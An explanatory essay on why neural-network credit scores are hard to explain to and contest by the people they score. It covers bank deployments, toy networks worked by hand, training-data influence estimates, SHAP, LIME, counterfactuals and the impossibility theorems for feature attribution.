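# Why neural-network profiles are hard to explain to the people they score, and what that means for contesting decisions

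## What a learned profile is and where a person meets it

A profile is an estimate about a person, such as the chance that she will default on a loan or that her benefit claim is fraudulent. An organisation makes it by comparing data about her with data about other people, and usually expresses it as a single number, called a risk score. In older systems, an official or a credit analyst wrote the formula for the score. In a learned profile, a computer program fits the formula to many past cases whose outcomes are known. Neural networks are one family of learned formulas, and are among the hardest to interpret.

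The person scored tends to encounter the profile at the end of the process, through a refusal letter or a colour on a clerk's screen. By then her data have passed through several steps, and different people can see different steps.

### From record to refusal letter

Dana, an invented applicant, asks her bank to raise her credit card limit. The bank has records of her balances and dated payments, and perhaps a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing histories from many lenders. Dana knows what she earned and paid, but not necessarily what the bank's records show, and such records can be wrong. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that the digital bank Nubank runs for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. The team's automated checks found a fault that altered transaction timestamps when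 customers repaid buy-now-pay-later purchases early. It is hard to see how a customer could have spotted that.

The bank uses the records to compute features, which are the inputs to the model. A feature might be the number of missed payments in the past year or average monthly spending. Nubank's system has 291 features of this kind, and staff can look up a customer's value for each. The network also takes in the amount (sorted into one of 21 size brackets), date and description of each raw transaction. It condenses the transactions into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the larger version that the team tested. The model uses these numbers as features too, but nobody chose them and none of them has a name. The engineers found that they could then remove 90% of the hand-made transaction features that had become redundant, with no loss in performance, but the features they removed were ones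 a person could have read.

The model turns the features into a score. At Nubank, the score estimates only whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months after the scoring date. It doesn't measure Dana's honesty or consider why she needs the money. Nubank scores its whole customer base in a daily batch, so a customer can have a score before she asks for anything. The bank's data scientists can see her inputs, her score and every number inside the model.

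Suppose Dana's score is 0.09, a 9% estimated chance of default. Her bank refuses anyone who scores above its threshold of 0.08. Managers set that threshold by deciding how much loss they will accept in order to lend more. A bank with a threshold of 0.10 would have approved her. Dana sees neither her score nor the threshold. The clerk may not see them either, because software often turns the score into a band. If amber covers scores from 0.08 to 0.15, a clerk who sees only amber cannot tell Dana from someone at 0.14.

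How much a person then contributes to the decision varies. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports what 13 banks told the European Central Bank about their use of AI. Banks sometimes automate small retail loans completely, while for other loans the model supports a human decision. But the banks meant different things by a "human in the loop", and in some cases the person took no part in the credit decision and only explained it to customers who asked.

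The notice comes last. In the United States, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome, and a refused consumer must receive either specific reasons or notice of the right to them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, the lender must disclose the principal factors it actually scored, though listing more than four is "not likely to be helpful". Under the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. If the score fell in an inconclusive range and an employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review.

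### A rule, a points table and a network

Suppose a written rule tells staff to refuse anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year, and Dana has three on file. The clerk can point to the rule and the payments. If one of the payments was recorded as missed by mistake, anyone can see that correcting it reverses the decision.

A points table awards points for each feature, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Analysts often fit the points to past data, so a learned formula can be perfectly readable. Even here, though, the "reason" for a refusal takes some choosing. The CFPB permits a lender to pick the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of those who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented figures for Dana:

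| Factor | Dana's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Use of existing credit | 10 | 13 | 18 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, her biggest shortfall is in length of residence (8 points, versus 3 for use of credit). Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfall is in use of credit (8 points, versus 3 for length of residence). Both methods comply with the rule, but the first reason listed in her letter depends on which method is used, even though her total score is the same.

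Both also need a separate score for each factor, which a neural network does not have. The basic part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $w$, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the total through a fixed curve $f$:

$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

A single unit is similar to a points table. A network groups many units into a layer and feeds their outputs to another layer. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary: an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers between them. A network is "deep" if it has more than one hidden layer. For a credit score, the final unit converts its total to a number between 0 and 1.

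Nobody types in the weights. They typically start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a past customer whose outcome is known, runs her data through the network to get a score $p$, and compares it with what happened, written as $y = 1$ for default and $y = 0$ for repayment. Nubank's engineers measured the error by cross-entropy, a standard formula:

$$L = -[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

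If the network gave a customer a 10% chance of default, the error is about 0.11 if she repaid and about 2.30 if she defaulted. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times across the data. Nubank had 203 million rows, each representing a customer at a particular date, and the larger of its networks has about 330 million weights. Every weight results from small corrections based on other people's histories, and no line in the file of weights sets how much a missed payment counts.

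After that, the weights normally do not change. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the ECB's newsletter article on the same workshops, reports that none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning once it was in use. A bank that keeps the inputs and the model version should therefore be able to reproduce Dana's score of 0.09 exactly, though explaining why she got that score is much harder.

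Judging by this small sample, most credit scores do not come from neural networks yet. The banks mainly used models that combine the results of many small flowcharts, called decision trees, and kept neural networks mainly for fraud detection. Some large firms are moving towards networks that read transaction histories. A recent paper, *CADENCE* (2026), lists such networks at Revolut, Visa, Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace. The Revolut network, described in *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), has up to a billion weights. Its training data cover 26 million user records and include people's payments, how they moved around the app and what messages they received. The team tested it on credit scoring among other tasks but published only relative improvements, because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive, so an outsider cannot tell how often the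 scores are wrong.

Neural networks appeal to lenders because they can be more accurate. Nubank's network achieved a 1.25% relative improvement in AUC over the bank's tree-based model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. The engineers say this improvement is three times the gain that usually makes a difference to the business.

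### Three sources of opacity

People call all of these systems "black boxes", using one term for several different problems. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes her scheme.

One source of opacity is secrecy. Dana's bank knows its threshold and keeps it from her. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity, since the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Another is lack of technical knowledge. Dana would not understand the bank's code if she saw it, although a statistician might. A third is the structure of the model itself. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities at once, and the result need not match any line of reasoning that a person, even one of the bank's own experts, could follow.

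A remedy for one of these does nothing for the others. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but Dana and her statistician would understand no more after seeing a billion published weights. An expert adviser can supply missing knowledge but cannot help if the company will not open the file. If the model's structure is the obstacle, somebody has to use a simpler model or add a separate method that produces explanations after the fact. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanation tools can address both missing knowledge and structure, while secrecy is harder to remove and perhaps not always worth removing. The tools can address structure only if they describe the model correctly.

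A simple formula can also be completely opaque to the people it scores. Many of the best-known disputed systems were not neural networks, though one used by the Chicago police was. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for US judges whether a defendant will reoffend, is probably the most studied. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade secrecy didn't prevent access. Metikoš, in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, disagrees and counts COMPAS among systems too complex to interpret directly. Both accept that the developer's secrecy has kept outsiders from checking, which may be why they disagree about what kind of system it is.

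Evidence from such systems is still useful for questions that do not depend on the formula, such as whether anyone corrects a wrong record, how officials treat a high score, which groups bear the errors, and whether appeals succeed. It cannot show whether a network's score can be traced to particular facts. According to Rost, defendants cannot inspect COMPAS or contest its inputs, and can challenge it only through ordinary appeal. If that happens with a tool simple enough to audit, a readable formula is not enough to make a decision contestable, and that conclusion carries over to networks. But we would learn little about networks from a successful challenge to a points table.

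### Four things Dana might want

When Dana asks "why?", she could be after any of four things, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

She might want a justification of the system. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word for the question whether it is defensible to use the model at all, across everyone it scores. Is it reliable, and is it fair? Experts answer from the model's overall track record, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the bank. None of this settles Dana's own case, since a model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about somebody. (Lawyers also talk of justifying a single decision, meaning that it met the legal tests.)

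She might want an explanation of the decision. In *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, Yeung and Weller (2018) take an explanation to mean reasons: which factors the decision-maker considered, how much weight each had, and how they added up to the outcome. By that standard the American refusal notice is only a partial explanation, because it names factors but can leave out their weights and how they were combined. Yeung and Weller add that an explanation is necessary but not sufficient to show that a decision was legally justified.

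Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time. If the bank tells Dana that she would qualify after paying down her card, she can do so and reapply. Huang and Grote point out that this is a cooperative arrangement in which she accepts the present refusal as correct.

Contesting a decision means challenging one that has already been made. Dana thinks the refusal is wrong and wants it reversed. EU law gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions, but that right is of little use without grounds for an argument. Huang and Grote define contestability in terms of information that can serve as "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They require evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, rather than proof that would overturn the decision. Dana must still find that evidence. Metikoš lists four places to look: the choice of features,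 the accuracy of the data, the patterns the model found, and the weight it gave each feature.

Recourse and contestation call for different information. For recourse, Dana needs to know what she can change. A discrimination claim will often depend on traits she can't change, such as her race or age, so a letter written for recourse may leave out the fact that would win her case. It may also fail to reveal an error in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. If the bank tells her that a ratio below some figure would have got her approved, and she knows that hers is already lower, she has found the error. If it tells her only that a higher income would have got her approved, she may miss the error and look for a better-paid job.

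To fix this kind of error, they propose that the bank show applicants the record and ask whether it is right. This works without anyone understanding the network, but it catches only mistakes in the data. They also assume, for simplicity, that the machine alone decides. The ECB's banks reported that an official has the final say on most lending beyond small retail loans. In those cases, the applicant also has to find out how the official interpreted the score.

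## Why a network's score cannot be traced back to single facts

A points table takes the same number of points from everyone for a missed payment, but in a neural network the effect of one fact depends on the other facts about the person. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this, and is small enough to calculate by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

Let $x_1$ be the number of payments an applicant has missed and $x_2$ the number of times she has recently changed address. The two hidden units are

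$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the fixed curve here. It leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. So $h_1$ becomes active once missed payments and address changes add up to more than one, and $h_2$ becomes active when address changes outnumber missed payments. The output unit combines the two, and the logistic function turns the result into a probability of default:

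$$z = -1 + 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or above. (Dana's bank used 0.08, but 0.5 makes the arithmetic easier, because it corresponds to $z = 0$.)

| Missed payments | Address changes | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $z$ | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | approve |
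| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | refuse |

An address change raises the score from 0.27 to 0.73 for a person with one missed payment, turning an approval into a refusal, but lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12 for a person with none. Whether moving house counts against someone in this model therefore depends on their payment history. The reason might be that people who pay on time move for better jobs, while people who have missed a payment move because they can't afford the rent. But training only adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and nothing in the weights confirms that explanation.

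A missed payment has no fixed effect either. It leaves the score at 0.27 for someone who hasn't moved, but raises it from 0.12 to 0.73 for someone who has. Suppose Dana has moved once and missed one payment, and asks which fact got her refused. Removing either one would reverse the decision, so there is no natural way to divide the 0.73 between them. Feature attributions, which divide a score among the features, have to adopt some convention for cases like hers.

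By contrast, in a points table with $z = -2 + 2x_1 + x_2$, an address change adds one point for everybody. The effect on the probability still varies (from 0.12 to 0.27 for someone with no missed payments, from 0.50 to 0.73 for someone with one), but the change always raises it, and a clerk can read the point off the table. A decision tree is also traceable. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of following a loan application through a tree, step by step, from income and credit history to the outcome.

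No table of this kind can reproduce the small network, because an address change would have to be worth both +2 and −1. An analyst could fix that by adding a line for the combination, so that an address change is worth −1, a missed payment 0, and having both a further +3. The table then gives all four people the same scores as the network. One such interaction is easy to add to a table, but there can be a great many of them. Nubank's 291 features form 42,195 pairs and about 4.1 million triples, and a network can use combinations of any size.

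The effect of an address change depends on which hidden units are active. When only $h_1$ is active, the formula simplifies to $z = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$, and an address change is worth +2. When only $h_2$ is active, it is worth −1. With both active it is worth +1, and with neither active it is worth nothing. The network is in effect four points tables, and the applicant's own data determine which one applies to her. A layer of 30 such units, with at least 30 inputs, can produce up to $2^{30}$ tables, or about a billion. Ostroukhov and colleagues use a smooth curve instead of $\max(0, \cdot)$, so Revolut's network changes gradually from one table to another.

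### Whole histories, spread over many units

Revolut's largest network has 45 layers that process each event and another 18 that process the history as a whole. Each layer combines values that the previous layer had already combined.

Both Revolut's and Nubank's networks are transformers, the design that also underlies chatbots. A transformer turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers, then recalculates each list, layer after layer, using the lists of other items. In Nubank's version, a transaction's list draws only on earlier transactions, and the last item's list summarizes the customer's whole history. In Revolut's, an event's list draws on both earlier and later events. In both networks, a €200 cash withdrawal has no fixed value, because the network can represent it one way after a salary payment and another way after a run of failed card payments. The wording of a payment description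 can also matter. When Revolut's team added a separate language model to read free text such as these descriptions, the AUC for credit scoring rose by 2.8%.

These interactions may also account for some of the accuracy. Braithwaite and colleagues compared two ways of combining transaction histories with the bank's other features. Training the two parts separately and then joining them improved AUC by 0.97%, while training them together produced the 1.25% gain mentioned earlier. The team attributes the difference to joint training letting the network learn interactions between the two kinds of data. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer's final training used only a fifth of the rows in the separate version. If the explanation is right, though, a bank that removed the interactions to make its scores traceable would lose some accuracy.

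In the small network, each hidden unit mixes the address change with the other input, so neither unit stands for something a person could name. This makes the score harder to explain. Large networks also learn patterns of their own, and they tend to represent each one by values across many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, studies have repeatedly found single units that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

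The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more patterns than it has dimensions to put them in. Two units can hold three patterns, for example, if each pattern is a direction in a plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first unit is part of all three patterns, so its value alone doesn't identify any of them. If only $A$ is present, a later layer can recover it by measuring how far the two values point in $A$'s direction. If $B$ and $C$ are both present, the values add up to $(-1, 0)$, and measuring along $B$'s or $C$'s direction gives only half strength for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this interference as the central problem, because a pattern is useful only to the extent that it can be read back despite the others.

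It is less certain how far superposition explains real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites toy networks as proof that it happens in at least some situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a unit with several meanings does not prove superposition, and that network designs permit superposition but do not make it inevitable. Tools can recover some of the patterns.

Besides its main credit model, Nubank has put sequence-reading networks into production for lending, income and spending, and for credit in a second market. Visa has published papers on two such networks. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a model that was trained on billions of transactions and has separate transformers for the details of a payment, the payment as a whole and the sequence of payments. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a much smaller, three-layer model that predicts sixteen attributes of a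 cardholder's next payment. Visa had tested it offline and was working towards full production. *CADENCE* applies transaction forecasting to business lending.

Research groups have done the same with whole lives. The best-known model, life2vec, learned from registry data on six million Danes and predicts outcomes such as early death. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts a language model to survey data that follow the same people over time, because training from scratch takes very large data sets. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) generates possible future events in a person's life, including when they happen and how long they last. These are research models, not systems for deciding claims.

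Some of these models also use facts about other people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) describes a network trained on about 19 million life sequences, which include data on each person's parents and partner and counts of their ties to neighbours, schoolmates and colleagues. To check the inputs to such a score, a woman would need her parents' records as well as her own. Banks also have reason to use data about other people. Revolut's network processes each customer's history separately, and it did 47.1% worse at detecting money laundering than the bank's existing system, which uses connections between customers.

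### No past case serves as the precedent

An official who refuses a claim can sometimes point to an earlier case that she decided the same way. Past cases also determined the network's weights, but the file of weights does not record how each case affected them.

Write $w_0$ for the full list of starting weights. After $T$ corrections, the weights are

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(w_{t-1})$$

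where $\eta$ is the size of each step and $g_t$ is the slope of the error for the customers used in step $t$. (Most training programs use a more elaborate version of this.) Each slope depends on the weights that all the earlier steps left behind. A past customer therefore affects the weights directly, and also indirectly by changing how the program responds to everybody who comes after her.

In the small network, the same two past cases can produce different scores for a new applicant, depending on their order. Suppose two past customers each had one missed payment and one address change, but one repaid and the other defaulted. To keep the example short, let the program adjust only the constant in the output unit, which starts at −1, with a step size of 1 (far larger than in practice). Each correction lowers the constant by the score minus the outcome. If the customer who repaid comes first,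 the constant falls to −1.73 and then rises to −1.30 after the defaulter, and a new applicant with the same two facts scores 0.67. If the defaulter comes first, the constant rises to −0.73 and then falls to −1.51, and the new applicant scores 0.62.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained the network twice, changing only the order of the first two examples of one class. Existing methods rated one of these examples as highly influential when it came early and much less influential when it came later.

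### What influence estimates recover

The influence of a past case is the difference it made to the score. If $s$ is Dana's score from a model trained on all the data $D$, the influence of case $k$ is

$$\text{influence}(k) = s(D) - s(D \text{ without } k)$$

Calculating the effect of case $k$ directly means training the model again without it. Repeating this for every case in Nubank's data would take 203 million more training runs, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The classic method, the influence function, calculates how the trained model would change if the case had slightly less weight in training.

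A points table fitted by logistic regression has a single best fit, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that the standard formula for estimating a training example's influence is then quick and close to perfect. A bank with such a table could work out how far a particular past customer had moved Dana's score. A neural network has many possible solutions, so the formula is no longer guaranteed to be accurate.

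Ilyas and Engstrom trained an image classifier, then retrained it many times, each time without a random 1% of the training images, and compared the actual changes in its errors with the predicted changes. Predictions from the best existing methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, reached 0.96. On a language model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

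MAGIC goes backwards through the training run, from the last step to the first, and adds up what each case contributed at each step, including its effect on later steps. It requires fixed starting weights, a fixed data order and a training method that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard methods don't. Explaining one prediction takes about as much computation as three to five training runs. Revolut's largest network took roughly two weeks to pre-train on 32 processors, so at that ratio, tracing one customer's score would occupy the same machines for six to ten weeks. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by measuring combinations of predictions in one pass and estimating the rest. Their estimates beat the alternatives on an image classifier and a small language model, but an exact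 answer still takes a separate pass for each prediction.

Even an accurate method may not produce a precedent. One percent of Nubank's data is about two million rows, and predicting the effect of removing them is different from finding the one case that decided Dana's. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of single cases on a small network trained on data about concrete. Removing one case had a real but tiny effect. When they compared individual training runs, random variation hid this effect, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. It approached 90% only after they averaged over hundreds of runs. They could therefore predict how a case affects such networks on average, but Dana's complaint is about the one network that scored her.

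Other results are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that benchmarks also conflict, and that on some of them plain text matching does better than methods that use the network's own slopes. This suggests that a list of "influential" cases may sometimes be little better than a list of similar ones. Similar cases might help Dana argue that the bank treated her differently from people like her, but their similarity does not show that they caused her score.

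*Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) examined an applicant for home-equity credit whom a model classed as a bad borrower but who had turned out to be a good one. Influence functions identified similar past customers who had also been good borrowers, which does not explain the mistake. I would not rely heavily on this result, because it covers a single applicant and the paper promotes a rival method, but a person refused credit in a case like this would want an explanation.

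Influence estimates look more promising for finding bad batches of data. Panda and colleagues designed a method that checks whether a group of cases changes the model by more than chance variation in training would. On a large language model, it reliably picked out examples they had planted to shift the opinions in the model's output. An auditor who suspected that one branch had miscoded its defaults might use such a method to check whether those records had distorted the scores. The auditor would need access to the training data, which Dana does not have.

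### What good records keep traceable

A bank can still show exactly what went into a score and what came out, but to do so it must save more than a copy of the customer's account.

A bank statement is not a reliable record of the data the model received. A payment can go from pending to approved to reversed, and its amount or description may change along the way, so Braithwaite and colleagues give the model each transaction as it stood on the score date. At Revolut, the latest events may not have reached the model when it calculates a score. When the team tested this by leaving out recent events, its credit-scoring measures fell by no more than 0.9%. Those measures describe customers overall, and the effect could be larger for someone whose missing event was a salary payment. The system also drops the oldest events of customers who have more than 6,500.

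A score re-run from saved inputs may not match the original to the last digit, depending on the hardware, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice still gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. Repeat runs on one device usually agree exactly, but different types of chip may add in different orders, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A result can also change with what else the chip is processing in the same batch, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Both effects could occur at Nubank, which can run its daily job on either of two types of chip and, on one of them, processes customers in batches of 22.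 The effects should be small enough to matter only to someone very close to the threshold.

| Record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the model read them | Whether a fact was wrong, missing or out of date |
| The model version, the rules for converting inputs, and the threshold | Whether this model really gave this score and decision |
| The type of chip and the batch | Whether the score matches to the last digit |
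| The training data, their order and the starting weights | How groups of past cases affected the score, at considerable cost |

The last row is achievable, at least for a model whose builders plan for it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) records a whole training run so that outsiders can check any step of it on ordinary hardware. They can confirm that the recorded data and steps produced the model's weights, but the check does not reveal what any one case contributed.

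For a person contesting a decision, the most useful item on the list is probably a re-run with a corrected record. Suppose Dana has one missed payment and one address change in the small network, and the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Her corrected score is 0.12, and she is no longer refused. If she has two missed payments and one address change, her score is 0.95, and removing one wrongly recorded missed payment only lowers it to 0.73, so the error did not decide her case. A correction can even make the score worse. For someone with no missed payments, deleting an address change that never happened raises the score from 0.12 to 0.27.

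Douglas argues that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, because explanations of complex ones are approximations. Running the model again with one fact corrected is an exception, since it shows exactly how that correction changes the score. But Dana has to know which fact is wrong, and the bank has to agree to the re-run.

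## What has been proved about explanations made after the score

A bank that cannot tell from its network why a person got a certain score can run a second program that feeds inputs to the trained network, records the outputs and produces an explanation of the score. Researchers have proved a lot about what these explanations can reveal. Most of the results are discouraging for someone who hopes to use an explanation to contest a decision, but a few point to evidence that would help that person more.

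### Four kinds of explanation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the network with a points table that is roughly right for people similar to the applicant. The program invents such people, runs them through the network $f$, and finds the points $w$ that come closest to the network's outputs:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\big[f(x') - w_0 - w_1x'_1 - \dots - w_dx'_d\big]^2$$

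Here $x'$ is an invented person, and $\pi(x')$ is the weight she is given in the fit, which is larger the more she resembles the applicant. The fitted points are the explanation.

Dana, the applicant whom the small two-unit network refused, has one missed payment and one address change. LIME can explain her total $z$ by fitting a straight-line approximation to the network's totals for only the four combinations of zero or one missed payment and zero or one address change. If all four count equally, the missed payment gets 1.5 points and the address change 0.5. If each difference from Dana cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, the missed payment gets 2.4 points and the address change 1.4. Both fits are correct, because the network's output does not follow a straight line and the best straight-line approximation therefore depends on how wide an area it has to cover.

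SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the score is the winnings:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values. In effect, the program reveals her features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when feature $i$ is revealed. The network needs a value for every feature, so the program fills in the hidden ones from a baseline, which may be one reference person or a group.

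The baseline is a person with no missed payments and no address changes, whose total is −1. If the program reveals Dana's missed payment first, the total stays at −1, and the address change then raises it to 1, so the missed payment gets 0 and the address change gets 2. If the program reveals the address change first, the total drops to −2, and the missed payment then raises it to 1, so the address change gets −1 and the missed payment gets 3. The averages are 1.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the address change. They add up to 2, the gap between Dana's total and the baseline's. With Nubank's 291 named features, an exact calculation would have to cover about $4 \times 10^{87}$ subsets, so practical software usually uses a sample or a shortcut.

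A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision $\hat d$:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat d(x') \neq \hat d(x)$$

Dana has two such explanations, because removing either the missed payment or the house move takes her score below this lender's threshold of 0.5. Each change alters one fact by one, so by that measure they are equally small. The lender can truthfully tell her either "You would have been approved if you had not missed a payment" or "You would have been approved if you had not moved house", and can choose which to give.

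An anchor is a rule $B$ that the applicant satisfies and that nearly guarantees the decision, whatever her other features are. Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision:

$$\text{precision}(B) = P\big(\hat d(x') = \hat d(x)\ \big|\ x' \text{ satisfies } B\big)$$

If the four combinations are equally common, "at least one missed payment" has a precision of only 0.5. "At least one missed payment and at least one address change" has a precision of 1, and by the formula for $z$, the network also refuses everyone with higher counts of both. This method is the only one of the four that shows Dana that the network refused her only because she had both.

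### The baseline can decide the main reason

SHAP's answer changes with the person to whom the program compares Dana:

| Baseline | Baseline's total $z$ | Missed payment | Address change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, no moves | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One missed payment, no moves | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| No missed payments, one move | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Each of these rows is correct. The move accounts for the whole difference between Dana and an approved applicant who had also missed a payment. The main reason on her refusal letter changes from row to row, even though Dana and the network stay the same.

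Using a group as the baseline still involves a choice, but makes it harder to see. SHAP averages the values it gets from using each member as the baseline. Suppose nobody in the group has moved, and some have missed a payment. Then Dana's main reason is the missed payment if more than two-thirds of the group have a clean record, and the move if fewer do. A bank could change which reason comes first by comparing her with only last year's applicants instead of all its customers.

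Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley attribution that differ only in how they fill in the hidden features. Some use a fixed reference person (the baseline), some draw from all customers, and some draw only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already revealed. The paper describes the fixed version as efficient but highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. That version is also the natural one for refusal letters, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapts it for that purpose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that there may be no neutral baseline to choose.

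The bank also has to choose which output to explain. The figures above divide up $z$ and give the missed payment three times as much weight as the move. Dividing up the probability of default instead, using the person with a clean record as the baseline, gives the missed payment 0.31 and the move 0.16, a ratio of about two to one. Dividing up the refusal (1 for refuse, 0 for approve) gives each fact exactly one half. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines this problem in credit models and recommends explaining whichever output the lender uses. For a refused applicant that would be the yes-or-no decision, so the explanation in Dana's case would have no main reason.

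Correlated features cause further trouble. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports that taking strong correlations into account had a profound effect on the Shapley values. The usual version of SHAP treats features as independent, so it runs the network on combinations that may not exist. Suppose everyone who moves house also misses a payment, and vice versa. SHAP still uses the network's total for someone who moved but missed no payment, which is −2. If the lender changed that total to 1, no real person's score would change, but the contribution of Dana's missed payment would fall from 1.5 to 0 and that of her move would rise from 0.5 to 2. A lender could exploit this to give harmless-looking reasons.

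### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with an agreed baseline, people tend to read more into an attribution than it contains. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution does not, in general, show which way a score would move if a feature changed. If savings contributed +1 to Dana's risk, she generally cannot conclude from this whether increasing her savings would raise or lower her risk.

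The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, the method treats each feature as if it stood alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the person.

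A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Dana has savings of 5 (in thousands), and the baseline consists of two people with savings of 0 and 10. Two models give these totals, with higher totals meaning more risk:

| Savings | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both models Dana's total is 1 and the baseline's average is 0, so any complete method attributes +1 to savings. But saving another thousand would raise her risk in model A and lower it in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

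They then treat the reader of an attribution as someone choosing between two hypotheses, such as "more savings would help" and "more savings would hurt". Specificity is her chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of accepting the second when that one is true, both taken for the worst possible model. However she uses the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

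Tossing a coin gives one half plus one half, so she has no guarantee of doing better than a coin.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near her value and bend elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Straight-line models such as points tables don't, and the standard methods recover their behaviour correctly. The proof is for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, which would leave out yes-or-no facts.

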